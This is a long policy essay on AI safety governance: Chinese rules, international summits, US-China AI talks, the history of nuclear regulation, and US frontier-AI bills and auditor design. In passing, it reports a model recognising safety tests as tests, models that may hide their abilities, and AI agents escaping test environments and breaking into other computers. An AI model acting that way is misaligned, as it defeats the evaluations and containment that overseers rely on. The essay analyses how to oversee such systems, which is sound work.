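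China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply the doctrine. In China Law Translate's English version, a single article requires companies to uphold socialist values, avoid content that undermines the state, prevent discrimination, and make their systems more accurate and reliable. Companies whose public services could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures don't apply to research that a company keeps in-house.

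A 2024 technical standard, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the assessment in more detail. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates socialist values, such as calls to overthrow the political system, and the rest cover discrimination, business misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers. The list does not include loss of control. A model must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. So although China had compulsory testing before most Western countries, it mainly tested what a model says to the public, not what it might do on its own.

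Chinese officials do discuss loss of control elsewhere. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from a national standards committee, warned that future systems might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. A second version in 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The frameworks show what officials worry about, but they are only guidance and do not oblige a developer to stop.

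The Chinese Communist Party is organised around political control, so it has an obvious reason to fear AI that nobody controls, and its stated concern about this need not be propaganda for foreigners. It would also like AI that obeys it perfectly, including when monitoring dissidents. Of the six tests, China does best on authority, because its regulators can keep a service off the market. It does badly on independence, because the main regulator answers to the Party, and on openness, because outsiders learn little about how individual models performed.

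### From Bletchley to Delhi

The first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, came closest to macrosecuritization, which means treating a danger as a threat to all humanity that justifies extraordinary measures. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration put the danger to people everywhere ahead of any rivalry between states, but it did not commit governments to any extraordinary measures.

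In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to set their own limits for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below those limits. Ten governments and the EU also agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led that November to an international network of safety institutes that did not include China.

The Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about investment. China signed its closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found the same move away from safety elsewhere. In 2023, the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued a code of conduct asking developers to test for self-replicating models. Its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Kraus attributes much of this, but not all, to the Trump administration.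 In late 2023, France had already joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules on general-purpose models, partly to protect the French start-up Mistral.

As AI summit declarations have gained signatories, their commitments have become weaker. More than 80 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026, but it dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and created no binding duties.

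In December 2025, the network of safety institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As with Britain's institute, the new name does not describe the work well. Before the change, members had jointly tested how AI agents handle fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information in different languages, and they still compare methods. Comparing methods is useful because two laboratories can get different results from the same model by asking questions differently. Scientists from rival states have also kept working together. Experts nominated by about 30 countries, including China, have advised on the International AI Safety Report, which Britain first commissioned after the Bletchley summit to review the evidence.

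### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and their officials held talks on AI in Geneva. The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But they signed nothing on guardrails, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that even "stability" meant different things in each.

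The first AI dialogue under Trump took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Xinhuanet's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the two leaders' written agreement on AI as its seventh item. They established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, scheduled the next exchange for November, and promised "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

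The White House published nearly the same text. It added that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

Neither text defines an incident. It was also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November, the public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

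On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for better coordination against AI's risks and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to the official account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The dispute over chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,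 tech disputes linger*, 2026).

The most striking result of the Shenzhen meeting comes only from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both sides had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The wording covers far more than the 2024 nuclear agreement, but a general who approves a list of a thousand targets in advance is "involved", and an attack by a single drone may not be "major". In the same interview, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

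Shared fear of an accidental war has produced a real but unfinished safety measure between China and the United States. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into an American power company, American officials would see an attack coming from China and might retaliate. A quick warning from Beijing could prevent that, and it would require no more trust than the Cold War hotline did. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two armed forces also plan an agreement on crisis communication, and that experts considered such steps important despite the lack of a breakthrough.

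### What secrecy prevents

A government can pass on a warning only if somebody tells it about the accident. A hotline between presidents is of little use if developers fail to notice accidents, as OpenAI did in July, or don't have to report them promptly.

To explain what its AI agents did, a government issuing a warning might have to disclose how capable a model is or which weakness the agents used to get out. A rival could exploit either. Officials will therefore be tempted to wait until they are sure an incident is serious, although the channel is most useful in the first few hours.

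Sharing good practice in testing will be difficult for the same reason. The Trump administration has kept its framework for reviewing models secret from the American public, so it seems unlikely to share much with Chinese officials. For a few weeks in September, it even stopped companies from giving new models to Britain's institute.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, but governments could share a good deal without helping anybody build a weapon. For example, they could share how they stop agents from leaving a test environment or how they check that a model isn't hiding its abilities. Better safeguards of this kind help both countries, whoever is ahead.

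The table compares the commitments of 2023 and 2024 with the position in December 2026.

| Test | Bletchley and Seoul | December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Delhi mostly about benefits; US–China channel for undefined incidents | Narrower at the summits, unclear in the talks |
| Strictness | Companies promised to set their own limits | No limits set by governments | No change |
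| Authority | Nobody could compel a state or a company | Nobody can | No change |
| Independence | Public institutes began comparing tests, without China | They continue under another name, still without China | No change |
| Openness | Published declarations | Two published sentences on the US–China channel, and an unwritten military understanding | Worse |
| Durability | Summits that depended on willing hosts | More summits, plus a channel that depends heavily on two leaders | Slightly better |

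### The Manchester Compact

In 2027, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

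Human control comes first on this list, so the compact's scope is closer to Bletchley's than to Delhi's. But the compact sets no limit on what anyone may build, and Burnham has not said how one country would check on another. The G20 works by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has already asked it not to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Britain's position is also awkward, because its business secretary opposes a law requiring the independent tests that the compact would encourage.

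China might be easier to persuade, at least on the wording, because Xi already says that AI must remain under human control. But Asia Times reports that Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July, and China may prefer leading those countries to signing a British text.

The most promising part of the compact is incident reporting, because Washington and Beijing have already accepted the principle. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. If those standards defined a reportable incident, such as an AI agent leaving its test environment and entering somebody else's computers, the two governments could adopt the definition for their own channel. They could do this without slowing down their developers or opening their laboratories to foreign inspectors.

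## Which institutional arrangements keep safety from being overruled?

An incident report does little good if officials who want the technology can ignore it. Until 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It employed good safety experts but repeatedly overruled them. Congress split the agency in two, which helped, although the new regulator also sometimes put the industry's costs before safety. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to regulate frontier AI, but Congress had not passed any of them by early December 2026.

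### One agency with two jobs

Congress founded the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and put civilians in charge. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, historians at the agency that replaced the AEC, describe the results in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010).

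In June 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety reported that there was too little evidence that a reactor planned near Detroit could run safely there. The commissioners withheld the report from the public and issued a construction permit in August. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and making its reports public. In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

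The AEC also hid its findings on how deadly reactor accidents could be. In the mid-1960s, its scientists estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people, compared with 3,400 in a 1957 study of a smaller reactor. The AEC did not release the new figure until 1973, when a lawyer threatened to sue.

The most serious dispute was about emergency cooling. By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that a melted core might break through the building meant to contain it, so the cooling had to work. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model was too small to prove that the cooling would fail in a real reactor, but the AEC had been licensing reactors on the assumption that it would work.

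The Atomic Energy Commission's regulators could not order the research that would have settled the safety question. The division that developed reactors controlled the safety research budget, and its head, Milton Shaw, prioritized a new type of reactor. Alvin Weinberg, who ran the government's Oak Ridge laboratory and kept raising safety concerns, lost his job in 1973. He later recalled a powerful congressman telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy.

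Regulators sometimes overruled their own safety experts. In 1972, the AEC safety expert Stephen Hanauer proposed that the agency stop accepting a cheap, compact type of containment. Joseph Hendrie, a senior regulator, found the idea attractive but wrote that such a reversal "could well be the end of nuclear power". The reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 had containments of this type, although a tsunami started that accident.

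### What the split cured

In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its research and weapons work to another new agency. Critics had argued for years that the same people should not both promote reactors and judge them. Walker and Wellock also point to the 1973 oil crisis, after which President Nixon wanted a separate licensing agency, partly because it might approve reactors faster. Pressure for economic growth therefore helped create an independent safety regulator.

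The split fixed the problem with research by giving the NRC its own research office. The NRC's five commissioners serve fixed terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. Companies also had to report serious defects.

But the NRC was still under pressure to keep reactors running. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months trying to get his superiors to take the problem seriously. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the NRC had sometimes "erred on the side of the industry's convenience".

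Davis-Besse was in trouble again in 2001, when NRC staff suspected cracks and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to save the owner money.

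A separate regulator no longer answers to officials responsible for building reactors, but it is still part of a state that needs electricity. Critics who think the NRC is too strict blame it for making nuclear power slow and expensive. They have a point, because people blame a regulator for accidents but rarely for power stations that were never built, which gives it a reason to be too cautious. Fixed terms also protect regulators less than they appear to. In June 2025, President Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson about four years before his term ended.

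### The proposals in Congress

The three strongest bills would each put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, have outsiders evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | How it would work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations check whether developers manage catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House in July with sponsors from both parties; Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised it |
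| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies enforce binding standards | Discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced by Democratic senator Adam Schiff |
| AI "kill switch" bill | The government can shut down or restrict risky models | Unveiled in the House in July |
| CAISI bill | Gives CAISI a basis in law | Approved by the House Science Committee in June |
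| Senate duty of care | The commerce secretary can demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps | Under negotiation in September |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the original FRONTIER Act still in committee in September, and its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the kill switch bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports the CAISI vote, and Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports the duty of care. Unlike the three strongest bills, the Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

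Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, because a new Congress starts then. Democrats will take control, so Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is likely to have more influence. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the six principles for an AI law that she published in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasises government testing. But Trump can still veto any bill the new Congress passes.

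Leicht wants Congress to pass modest legislation quickly, before the executive branch gains more power. He warns that laws written in the panic after a disaster tend to give that branch even more power, as the Patriot Act did after the September 2001 attacks. But waiting has had some benefits. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, while its successor four months later would not.

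### A duty that courts can enforce

A law protects safety better if people can sue an agency that ignores it. In 1969, Congress required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did as little as it could, and local campaigners sued over a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. In 1971, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the AEC's reading of the law made "a mockery of the Act" and ordered it to consider environmental effects properly. Ten years earlier, unions had lost a Supreme Court case against the Detroit reactor because the 1954 Atomic Energy Act left the judgement about safety largely to the AEC.

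The Center for American Progress wants every government restriction on an AI model to be disclosed and open to challenge in court, and perhaps to be reversible by Congress. This would have let Anthropic appeal when it lost Fable for 19 days, but it mainly protects companies from too much regulation. To protect the public as well, a law would also have to let outsiders sue when the regulator fails to act, as the campaigners did at Calvert Cliffs.

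Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that American courts would probably accept a system of approvals for AI models, but only if Congress clearly authorises it. They worry more about speed, since agencies usually have to propose a rule, collect comments and answer them before the rule takes effect.

Delay is a serious problem for the SAFE AI Act too. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about 12-fold in those 18 months (2^(18/5) ≈ 12). Congress could reduce the problem by writing a few temporary rules into the law itself.

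### Civilians beside the spies

Leicht's other main remedy is to keep civilian agencies involved, because elected politicians and the public can see more of what these agencies do. By contrast, nobody outside can catch a mistake the NSA makes in its role in the secret federal framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for which models need review and decides which models meet it.

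The federation proposes using research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their staff have security clearances, and the centres do not depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the Pentagon, so they would be less able to resist pressure from a defence secretary than from a company such as OpenAI.

The CAISI bill would make it harder for a president to close the civilian testing centre by decree. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026), apparently the same bill, lists threats such as tampering, data leaks, stolen models and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Testing would still depend on voluntary agreements. The law could therefore make the centre permanent but leave it with a narrow job and little power. That is worth having, as long as Congress doesn't then treat the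 issue as settled.

Civilian status is also no guarantee of caution. The AEC was a civilian agency.

### Examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy outline from November 2026, treats AI like nuclear material. The outline, which appeared on The Washington Sun's website, is not a bill and names no author or sponsoring office.

Under the plan, the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI models within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each would require certain safeguards, just as a laboratory handling Ebola needs stronger protections than one handling a common cold virus. Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and buildings,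 and check the safeguards while developers were still building each model.

Under the outline, military AI systems for high-risk missions would also need independent tests before use, and a supplier that knowingly hid a serious risk could have to pay for the harm.

This plan is strong, and it uses the language of national security while still addressing loss of control, but the hazard is hard to measure. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and biologists know roughly how deadly Ebola is, but a model's danger depends on abilities that testers have to draw out. GPT-6.2 Astra identified most of the British institute's tests as tests. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could be assigned a lower hazard level than its abilities warrant.

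Examiners who work on site can also miss problems or fail to get them fixed. The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor lid. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023. Examiners need the power to stop work. A rule that certain findings automatically stop it would help even more, because nobody would have to decide when to confront the company.

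The SAFE AI Act would give its evaluators some of this power. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, covering the months when a model may be helping to build its successor. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require people to stay involved in AI research. No other bill deals so directly with the danger the British institute's directors described in their letter.

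### Who pays the examiner?

The FRONTIER Act relies on private evaluators instead. Each very large developer would write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a licensed "independent verification organization" would assess whether it was adequate. Companies would also have to report serious incidents and could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A 90-day violation could cost $90 million, which a large developer would notice more than the one-off fines in the state laws. According to BillTrack50's summary, the July version also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

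King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it does not write into law technical standards that would soon be out of date. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, adds that competing evaluators would improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of a bad one. Leicht also hopes that good private evaluators will give the intelligence agencies less of an excuse to take over.

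There are two problems with this design. The word "adequate" leaves private firms to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, a decision the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr thought elected representatives should make. Competition could also reward leniency. A developer that can choose among five evaluators has an incentive to pick the least demanding one, and the government may discover this only after an accident.

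An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of different rules, run with the regulator. For some factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

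An AI law could copy the Gujarat arrangement by charging every large developer a fee and letting the regulator assign the evaluator. With only a few qualified evaluators, random assignment would be less effective than in Gujarat, but paying evaluators centrally would still work.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The deadline makes the question urgent, because developers that pick auditors in a hurry will probably pick people they already know.

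### Finding out what went wrong

Some of Leicht's remedies are meant to get information from companies. He cites the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand documents and testimony but cannot regulate airlines. Congress made it fully independent in 1974 so that investigators could criticise transport officials who might have contributed to a crash.

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI cooperated. An investigator with subpoena power would not need a developer's consent, and a law could also require developers to keep their agents' records for investigators to examine. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A thorough public account of the failure would help legislators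 write such rules.

An investigator's advice can go unheeded for decades. The transport board and its predecessors recommended automatic braking for trains from about 1970, but Congress required it only in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. Investigations also start only after an incident, so their value for AI depends on near misses coming before a disaster.

Whistleblowers can give an earlier warning, as Creswell tried to do. Congress gave nuclear whistleblowers legal protection in 1978. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel former employees' already earned shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never used them, but the threat may well have been enough to keep people quiet. An early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have set federal standards for protecting whistleblowers, according to a document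 from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call (2026).

Legal protection for whistleblowers works slowly, because an employee may wait years for a court to order compensation. It is also hard to apply to classified work, where an employee may commit a crime by telling the wrong person. Leicht wants to extend this protection to people working on joint defence projects between developers and the government. They would need a legal way to report to a cleared official outside their own agency or to a congressional committee.

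Publishing test methods lets outsiders judge how good a test is. AI testers could publish what they measure, how many trials they run and what counts as failure, while keeping the questions secret. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, which would make it harder to favour the president's friends.

| Arrangement | Test it mainly protects | Main weakness |
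|---|---|---|
| Law with judicial review | Durability, and scope if the law names the harms | Slow, and companies can use the courts to block safety orders |
| Civilian agency beside the NSA | Independence from the security services | Presidents can replace its leaders |
| Government hazard levels | Strictness | Models may hide what they can do |
| Examiners with power to stop work | Authority | They may get too close to the company |
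| Outside evaluators | Independence from developers | Companies may choose lenient ones |
| Investigators and whistleblowers | Openness about failures | Others can ignore what they find |
| Published methods | Openness about tests | Developers may train models to pass |

### Inside and outside

All of these arrangements can decay if nobody outside government is watching. Dryzek and colleagues therefore propose a dual strategy, in which part of a movement works inside the state and part works outside it. They want different people in each role, because an adviser who publicly attacks the minister will soon lose the position.

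When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held public hearings on emergency reactor cooling in 1972, Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists questioned its witnesses for weeks. They knew what to ask partly because worried AEC researchers had talked to them. The historian Brian Balogh argues in *Chain Reaction* (1991) that disagreements among the government's own experts gave outside critics much of their material. The researchers who ran the experiments could not force a hearing, but outside critics could use the researchers' knowledge to challenge the AEC publicly.

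METR and Redwood Research, which examined OpenAI's systems after the July attack, depend on developers for access. METR has long refused payment for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of models and computing power. Its dependence on access did not stop it from giving an unflattering account of the attack. But OpenAI could have refused to let the investigators in, and another company might.

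The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, can criticise AI companies more harshly because it does not need access to their unreleased models. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and its reviewers criticised the industry's move into military work. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules. But without testing unreleased models, the institute also knows less about the companies it grades. Anthropic got the top grade partly for being open, and graders cannot mark a company down for a danger that nobody outside it knows about.

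The arrangement's main weakness is that few people can do this work. Paul Christiano founded the organisation that METR grew out of, then joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Such moves make government better informed, but they risk breaking Dryzek's second condition for useful inclusion, which was that it should not drain the movement outside government. The FRONTIER Act could drain that movement further by creating well-paid work for licensed evaluators. An evaluator that needs a government licence and a developer's cooperation also has reason to avoid criticising either.

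Some evaluators should therefore stay unlicensed, and the law could make that easier. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test public models in good faith or suspend their accounts. Congress could make that protection a legal right and fund some of the research through grants that neither the regulator nor the companies control.
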